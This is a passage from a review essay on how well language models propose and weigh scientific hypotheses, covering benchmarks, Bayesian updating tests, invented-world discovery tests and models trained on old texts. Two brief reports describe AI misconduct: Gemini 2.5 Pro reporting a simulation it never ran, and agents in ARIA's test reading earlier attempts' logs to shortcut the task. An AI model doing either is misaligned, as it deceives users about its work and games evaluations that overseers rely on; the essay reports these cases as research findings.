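The bound is correct for independent draws, but the draws in the experiment were not independent. With 160 independent draws, even the best possible generator, which gives every hypothesis the same probability, would find on average only 1 − (159/160)¹⁶⁰, or about 63 per cent, of 160 hypotheses. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered more than 70 per cent, and the best models recovered almost all the hypotheses on the smaller problems. They could do this because the prompts included their earlier proposals, which helped them avoid repeats.

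The models covered more hypotheses than any independent sampler could be expected to, but they still repeated hypotheses when they had access to their earlier proposals. The comparison suggests that a record of earlier hypotheses may help the Explainer in the Scientist AI design more than additional fresh samples would.

### More samples and more complex hypotheses

Chen and colleagues also tried simple remedies on the hardest Boolean task. Changing the settings that control the randomness of a model's output made little consistent difference. When models were allowed three times as many proposals, Claude Opus 4's recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points, but GPT-4o's fell by 1.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9.9. Extra proposals can't remove hypotheses a model has already found, so the lower scores probably reflect chance or differences between the runs. The results showed no sign of a large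 improvement from extra sampling.

The models mostly proposed short rules, with at least 96 per cent of each model's valid proposals on this task using three logical operators or fewer. Chen and colleagues therefore tried *complexity-stratified decoding*, asking for hypotheses with no operators, then one, then two, and so on. Before this change, none of the seven models found any of the valid rules with more than three operators. Afterwards, Grok 4 found 17 per cent of them, three other models found 3 per cent, and three still found none.

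Overall recovery rose for four models and fell for three. Claude Opus 4 went from 18 to 26 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 26 to 6 per cent. The percentages are all consistent with a single problem that has 78 valid rules, 29 of them complex. If so, Grok 4 recovered five more complex rules, and the three models with smaller gains recovered one more each. The method also divided the proposals among the levels according to how many valid hypotheses each level contained, which a scientist would not know.

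A preference for short rules is not a mistake in itself, and the Scientist AI's prior also favors them. Recovery counts every valid hypothesis equally, so a model could score badly even if it missed only improbable ones. A model that never produces a complex rule has a more serious fault, because later evidence might rule out all the simple ones.

Some models also stopped too early. In one problem, a single observation left 40 valid rules, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23, Grok 4 found 22 and GPT-4o found 9. Chen and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for phrases that explained why they stopped. They found a claim that the list was complete in GPT-4o's reasoning, and phrases implying that the list was sufficient in the other two. The people in the Oklahoma experiments overrated their lists in much the same way, but one problem is weak evidence of how often models do this.

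Finally, Chen and colleagues used real data on whether yeast survived when researchers disabled one or two of six genes. GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every hypothesis that fitted the data, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 86 per cent. Claude Opus 4, Llama and GPT-4o proposed no valid hypotheses. Chen and colleagues mention more than 100 hypotheses consistent with the yeast observations, but the recovery and uniqueness scores are all multiples of one seventh, so the models probably had only about seven to find. The strong results therefore agree with those on the small artificial problems.

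All of these hypotheses can be written in a simple language given in the prompt. The test measures how thoroughly a model searches a known space, which is easier than thinking of a new kind of theory. Failure suggests that a model would also struggle with harder searches, but success would not show that it could have invented general relativity.

### Newer models

*HypoSpace* tested models released in 2024 and 2025. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested seven others, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on problems with many correct answers. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Each answer came from a separate conversation, so these draws were independent, as the coverage bound assumes.

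GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 of the harder colouring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct. But the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two answers to the same problem matched 95 per cent of the time; they would have matched about 19 per cent of the time if the model had spread its answers evenly. On a smaller set of problems, with 512 attempts at each, the average was still only 1.72 different colourings. All seven models concentrated their answers in this way across the benchmark.

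d'Aliberti and colleagues trace the problem to a common training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It rewards every correct answer equally, so it gives a model no reason to keep several. An answer that starts out slightly more common appears more often in training, receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. In 14 of 15 comparisons, this kind of training reduced the variety of a small model's correct answers.

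As a remedy, d'Aliberti and colleagues propose storing one example of each distinct solution the model finds and training on all the stored examples equally. This improved both accuracy and variety. GFlowNets, which learn to produce hypotheses in proportion to their scores, are designed for a similar result. But d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that their own method retains only what sampling finds. It can keep a model from forgetting an unusual solution, but it cannot supply one the model has never produced.

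An important limit of the test is that nobody asked the models for different answers. A person asked the same question 512 times might also keep giving the same correct reply. Wording also mattered, since GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost one more distinct solution in every eight correct answers when the researchers removed hints from some algebra problems. The results show what models do by default, and developers may be able to get more variety by asking for it.

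### Asking several models

Different models may tend to produce different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared eight answers from a single model with a mixture of four answers from each of two models. For every pair of models, the mixture contained more distinct solutions than the average for the two models alone, but only by 0.1 to 0.3.

Mixing models also brought only a modest gain on more open questions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which 12 models from four companies read research papers and proposed hypotheses to extend them. On one set of papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones by a measure that discounts similar answers, while ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. Pooling people's lists had a similar limit in the Oklahoma experiments.

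Comparisons with people suggest that language models have some gaps in common. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) found that human scientists' theories varied more in meaning than those of language models. According to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), models that reason before answering propose a wider range of hypotheses than those that do not, but every model tested was less likely than people to propose that an effect or relationship does not exist.

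These studies mostly measure how similar hypotheses are, not coverage. Two hypotheses can use nearly the same words but differ on the point that matters, and a varied set can still omit the true one. *Before the Action* (2026) uses a rubric to score sets of hypotheses for breadth and distinctness. It can therefore credit a good idea that is not on a reference list, but without a complete list it cannot count the ideas a model missed.

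### Searching data and choosing experiments

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) also scores answers against a known list but gives the model much less help. Its benchmark has 15 large artificial datasets containing 351 planted mechanisms, such as a discount that affects sales only above a certain size. The system receives the data and the outcome to explain, but must work out which variables are relevant and how many mechanisms there are. All the systems based on language models used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best, HypAgent, recovered 51 per cent of the mechanisms, and the coding agent Claude Code recovered 39 per cent.

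HypAgent missed 172 mechanisms. In 53 cases it overlooked the relevant variable. In the other 119 it found a relevant variable but got the form or size of its effect wrong. A wrong form can still reflect a missing idea, as it did in Hall's law of gravity.

Each time HypAgent accepts a hypothesis, it subtracts what that hypothesis explains and searches the remainder. Without this step, duplicates increased by 69 per cent and recovery fell by 12 percentage points. The method works well when several causes operate at once. It would not help find a rival explanation for the same facts, because subtracting those facts also removes the evidence for the rival. The answer list may also have gaps, since another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the planted mechanisms.

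A model can also miss an idea because of the experiments it chooses. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to discover an equation by choosing where to take measurements. The true curve had a narrow peak in a region with no initial data. Both models measured that region less often than a random search did. One of them mostly measured where its candidate equations disagreed, and it missed the peak in every trial because it used its measurements to distinguish between nearly identical curves. A Scientist AI could neglect the bending of starlight for the same reason. Runs succeeded when the model measured the region without initial data early and investigated the anomaly it found.

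### Weighing a list of hypotheses

Models do much better when they are given the hypotheses and only need to weigh them. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models update their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires.

Filbry and colleagues first checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50 per cent chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55 per cent chance that someone else would. Anyone who paid 50 cents for a bet on the first outcome and 55 cents for a bet on the second, each returning $1 if it won, would spend $1.05 and be certain to get back only $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they found such inconsistencies in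 more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of question. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

They then built ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model receives the prior for each class and all the information needed to calculate the likelihoods. In each of up to six rounds, it chooses an experiment, gets the result and updates its probabilities. Because the worlds are invented, the answers cannot be in its training data.

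Models that answered without reasoning first ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. In a smaller example with four classes, Gemma 4 31B without reasoning gave two of them 64 and 36 per cent, when the correct figures were 97 and 3. With reasoning, it gave exactly the right answer. On the simpler ProteinWorld problems, modern reasoning models came very close to the correct posteriors, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic.

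In a harder version, the likelihoods have no exact formula, so the model needs to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but when it could not run code, it reported the results of a simulation it had not run. In one example, it assigned 85 per cent to a class whose ideal probability was 26 per cent. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two classes whose ideal probabilities were 16 and 26 per cent. When it could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and its probabilities almost matched the ideal ones.

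These results are encouraging for the half of the Scientist AI design that weighs hypotheses, but they depend on someone supplying the likelihoods. In ProteinWorld, the researchers also supply a complete list of hypotheses.

Their other test, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, comes closer to real research because the model has to produce the list of candidates itself. Reasoning again helped a great deal, and Gemma 4 31B's updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Strict Bayesian updating could never give any probability to an animal missing from the first list, so Filbry and colleagues deliberately break Bayes' rule by asking the model for new candidates after each answer. Their measure of how well the model updates covers only the animals currently on the list, so a model could score perfectly while the right animal was missing.

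## AI systems at work on open research questions

Nobody has a full list of possible answers to an open research question, so researchers cannot compare an AI system's proposals with one. They can still examine what the system finds that people missed, or record what it proposes as it works. They can also hide a theory from it by inventing a world or by training it only on texts that predate the theory.

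### A faster algorithm that people had missed

In October 2026, computer scientists published an AI discovery that refuted two hypotheses they had relied on for years. Each hypothesis was that no method can solve a certain problem much faster than the textbook method.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 5, 9, the first three do. For a list of *n* numbers, the textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to *n*², so doubling the list quadruples the time. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, such as towns on a road map. For *n* points, the textbook methods take about *n*³ steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 3.

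*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. With the new 3SUM method, doubling a very long list multiplies the time by about 3.998 instead of 4. The method may have no practical use because its fixed overhead is enormous. But the hypotheses concerned only the exponents, so even a tiny reduction refutes them. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm and checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

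Nobody had proved either hypothesis. People believed them mainly because they had failed to find anything faster. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite twelve papers from 1976 to 2018 on speeding up the shortest-paths calculation, none of which lowered the exponent. Computer scientists had also proved that a faster method for certain other problems would give a faster method for these two, so every failure on those other problems looked like further evidence for the hypotheses. This is the no-alternatives argument applied to algorithms instead of theories, and it led to the wrong conclusion even though many able people had searched for decades.

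The main ingredients were also old. Both problems reduce to multiplying two tables of numbers when only some entries of the result matter. The new algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which uses an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, and skips the calculations that don't contribute to any wanted entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Like the common-cause theory of heredity, the algorithm required little that was new, but nobody had thought of it.

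A missed algorithm is easier to recognise than a missed theory of nature, because success is defined exactly and a proof can show that the algorithm achieves it. If someone had proposed general relativity in 1750, no proof could have shown that it was right, and astronomers could not yet make the observations that favour it over Newton's theory. Developers can also train a model by rewarding proofs that pass a check, but they have no such check for a theory that fits the evidence no better than its rival.

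The case shows that an AI system can find an alternative that experts have missed. But people heard about this search because it succeeded, so it does not show how often AI systems miss alternatives themselves. The new method also does not refute other central hypotheses, including one about how quickly a computer can tell whether a logical formula can be true.

### What a research agent proposes

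An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to results. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a system that makes an agent record its hypotheses. Takahara and Mizoguchi gave an agent based on GPT-5.5 three questions in materials science whose answers nobody knew beforehand. For each question, the agent had to work out which crystal structure a particular computer model of atomic forces favours for each compound in a family, and why.

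The agent gives each hypothesis a probability when proposing it, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. It proposed between 10 and 20 hypotheses per question, and gave higher probabilities to those that built on its earlier work.

| Where the hypothesis came from | Mean probability when proposed |
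|---|---|
| Proposed from scratch | 0.35 |
| Inspired by earlier hypotheses | 0.56 |
| Refined from an earlier hypothesis | 0.70 |
| Merged from several earlier hypotheses | 0.81 |

Evidence sometimes changed the agent's opinion considerably. The agent first gave a textbook explanation based on the behaviour of electrons a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It raised the probability of another hypothesis about differences in the size and bonding of atoms from 0.45 to 0.83. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested its favourites severely enough.

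The merged hypotheses give some reason to worry about the second possibility. If a merged hypothesis asserts everything its parents do, it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. If four independent claims each have a probability of 0.95, the chance that all four are true is 0.81. In one run the agent merged four hypotheses into a general rule, merged that rule with others, and ended with a probability of 0.97. That figure could be right if the mergers corrected earlier mistakes and new tests supported the result. The agent did check its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

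A record like this would have helped with the dispute about whether Darwin rejected the common-cause idea or never had it. A hypothesis that the agent proposes and rejects stays in the log. But the agent may consider ideas without registering them, and the log cannot show how many good explanations the agent never considered. The system also does not require a catch-all probability, so the 0.97 includes no explicit allowance for a better rule that nobody has proposed.

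Without the protocol, an agent with the same tools and language model spent 83 per cent of its research steps on tests and none on explicitly revising a probability. Each agent was run three times, but the difference is large. The protocol seems to make agents weigh their hypotheses more carefully, which is different from thinking of more hypotheses.

### Invented worlds with hidden rules

Researchers can count the rules an AI system misses if they invent the rules themselves. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), ARIA, a British agency that funds research, describes such a test. ARIA built five virtual worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each had about five rules, which produced behaviour unlike anything on Earth. An AI agent called Albert had up to 24 hours to discover them with three to six simulated instruments. It proposed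 several hypotheses at a time, chose one to test, ran the experiment and repeated this until it decided it had the full theory or ran out of time.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, where Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any of the other worlds, which had some rules that none of the models ARIA tried found. Scores had risen a lot across models released over about six months, so newer models may do better.

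ARIA's scoring makes the models look more reliable than they are. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result. A model with a 30 per cent chance of finding every rule in a single run would have a 66 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three. ARIA also did not penalise wrong rules, so its score measures what *HypoSpace* calls recovery but does not measure validity. An agent could get full marks by listing five true rules and ten false ones.

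Even so, the models found rules that they could not have memorized. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of future training data, so outsiders cannot judge how far the rules depart from known science. A rule that reverses a familiar effect would be much easier to think of than one that needs a new concept. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead of working out the rules again, and ARIA had to block this.

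### Using errors to prompt new models

An AI system can use its own errors as a sign that its list of hypotheses is incomplete. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes a system that does this:

1. Score each model on the current list by Bayes' rule.
2. Choose an experiment on which the listed models disagree, and run it.
3. Check whether the best model fits the data well enough.
4. If it does not, give a language model the data and, where possible, details of the errors, and ask for new models. Score these too and keep the best.

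This automates the kind of model checking that Gelman and Shalizi recommend. Murphy uses the language model only in step 4 and ordinary numerical methods in the other steps.

In ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated problems, the system must find a formula that predicts the speed of a chemical reaction from seven quantities, such as temperature and acidity. It starts with three measurements, nine standard formulas and up to 12 suggestions from the language model, then chooses 22 more experiments. In one example, it asked for new formulas at the 6th and 15th measurements because the ones it had fit poorly. A formula from the second request sharply reduced its errors. On the problems where Murphy could compare all the methods, the system needed substantially fewer experiments than the others to make good predictions.

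The system did not always find the right kind of formula. In another example, the true speed kept rising as a power of the concentration of one chemical. After 15 measurements, the system selected a formula in which the speed levels off, and it missed the benchmark's standard of accuracy. A competing system met the standard with a formula closer to the true one.

Murphy also tested the system on simulated diabetes patients and simulated nerve cells. For one patient, the system added hidden quantities to its model to represent the delayed effects of insulin. The nerve cells behave partly at random because the channels in their membranes open and close at random. For one cell, models that included this randomness had a prediction error of 0.38, compared with 7.41 for models that left it out. Murphy chose which versions of the system could include randomness, so the system did not discover the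 need for it.

Step 3, like other model checks, cannot reveal an unknown rival that fits the data equally well, and step 2 looks only for experiments for which the *listed* models predict different results. Murphy scores a system on how well it predicts new experiments, not on whether it has found the one true mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict the same results. A high score is therefore as compatible with Stanford's instrumentalism as with realism.

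*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and Choi, 2026) describes a similar system that also reports errors back to a language model. On four benchmarks, the system predicted better than other language-model agents and recovered the exact form of the true equation more often. Feeding errors back seems to work better than asking for hypotheses once, at least when the current hypotheses make noticeable errors.

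### Models trained only on old texts

The closest test of Stanford's question would be to give a model only what scientists knew at some date and see whether it proposes the theory they later adopted. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on texts up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on reporting in *Nature*, describes early attempts at this kind of test.

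To get a model that knows nothing after a certain date, researchers have to train it from scratch. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to act as if it lacked later knowledge does not reliably remove that knowledge.

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on pre-1900 texts and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The prompts described observations that physicists could already make, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which helped lead to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the suggestion. Its attempts mostly failed, and Zhang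 reports that it usually imitated the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

Even the answer about pulses is hard to interpret. The particle theory of light was in print long before 1900, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. Readers who know the later theory may also see it in a vague answer.

Hla's notes on the GPT-1900 models describe two further problems. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* discloses that the standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, and describes a stricter version trained on filtered texts. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes extra training on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The model is therefore given the observations that matter, whereas physicists had to identify them for themselves.

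Later knowledge is hard to keep out of a language model trained on historical texts. Nick Levine and colleagues trained Talkie on English texts from before 1931, but Zhang reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) notes that Talkie could also say who was US president in 1936.

Luo and colleagues took more precautions with their own model, TypewriterLM, which has a cut-off of 1913. Digital copies of old books often contain modern additions, so they removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes. They also trained the model to converse using answers taken from old documents, because answers written by a modern model would have introduced modern ideas. To check the cut-off, they measured how well the model predicted the text of descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Models trained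 on old texts did worse on events after their cut-offs, while a modern model's performance stayed fairly level. They tested TypewriterLM's knowledge and general ability, but not whether it could invent a theory developed after its cut-off.

Their results suggest that these models are too weak for a failure to invent relativity to be much evidence about stronger AI systems. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, TypewriterLM got 27.9 per cent right and GPT-1900 got 23.9 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing and 51.6 per cent for a small modern model. The modern wording of the questions puts the older models at a disadvantage, but a model that does little better than chance on school science is unlikely to invent relativity.

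*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends testing whether a model can find principles like Einstein's when given only observations made before relativity and the requirement that its theory be consistent. If a model trained only on text from before relativity succeeded, that would show that AI can generate at least one theory that was unconceived at the time. Failure would be informative only if the model could solve hard problems in the physics of its own period. Repeating the test with many theories and training cut-offs would let researchers estimate how often a particular method of generating theories misses one that scientists later adopt, which they cannot estimate from the historical record.

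### Zahavy's argument about new axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot invent a theory like general relativity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, and induction finds a rule in many examples. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. The argument then runs as follows:

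1. Einstein did not reach general relativity by induction. Newton's theory fitted almost all the data, and astronomers explained Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet.
2. Einstein could not have deduced the theory's axioms, because deduction has to start from axioms.
3. Einstein reached them by abduction, using an imagined physical experience. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and a person in an accelerating lift feels something just like it, so gravity and acceleration must be closely connected.
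4. Language models manipulate words and symbols without any physical experience to draw on, so they cannot make this leap.

Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. He suggests connecting AI to simulated worlds, where it can act and see what happens, so that it could come up with such assumptions itself.

The first step in Zahavy's argument is close to Stanford's. Training a model to reduce its prediction errors creates little pressure to replace a theory that makes hardly any, even if a better one exists. The Model Discovery Agent has this limit too. But Zahavy accepts that an AI system could detect the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light. A system that searched for new theories whenever two accepted ones conflicted could have started before any measurement contradicted their predictions.

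The claim about physical experience is weaker. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in separate amounts. Planck was trying to solve a mathematical problem about the radiation from hot bodies and did not need to imagine any bodily experience. They also report Zheng-Xin's objection that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. Einstein could not have taken that route in 1907, but it shows that the theory does not depend on one particular thought experiment.

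Balani and Panda think language models lack something else, physical consequences for being wrong. In their view, a system gives up a basic rule only when it faces such consequences. This seems too strong as a general claim about revising hypotheses. The agent that Takahara and Mizoguchi studied gave up several hypotheses after testing them, even though being wrong had no physical consequences for it. However, none of those hypotheses was as basic as Planck's.

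ARIA's results count against a broad version of Zahavy's claim, because language models discovered unfamiliar rules using only instrument readings. Zahavy could reply that the experiments gave the models enough data for induction. Other evidence supports his doubts about learning from data alone. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Zhang reports that the model produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. This is evidence that a model can learn from data without finding the law behind them, but it does not show that physical experience would have helped.

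The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis does not directly contradict Zahavy, who limits his proposal about physical experience to the physical sciences. The algorithm also combined existing mathematics in a new way and did not need new axioms. Ross King, who worked on an early robot scientist called Adam, takes a similar view in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), where he writes that getting a machine to invent concepts its designers did not specify is an unresolved challenge.

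Zahavy does not report an experiment, so his claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap goes beyond his evidence. Hassabis's 1911 cut-off would not test the claim properly. Einstein published the connection between gravity and acceleration in 1907, so a complete library up to 1911 would contain it, and Hla's prompt about the lift gave the model much of the same idea. Much of the hard work left for a model with that idea would be the mathematical derivation that Zahavy thinks a model could manage. To test the leap, researchers would need a capable model trained only on data from before 1907 and a prompt that does not mention the lift.
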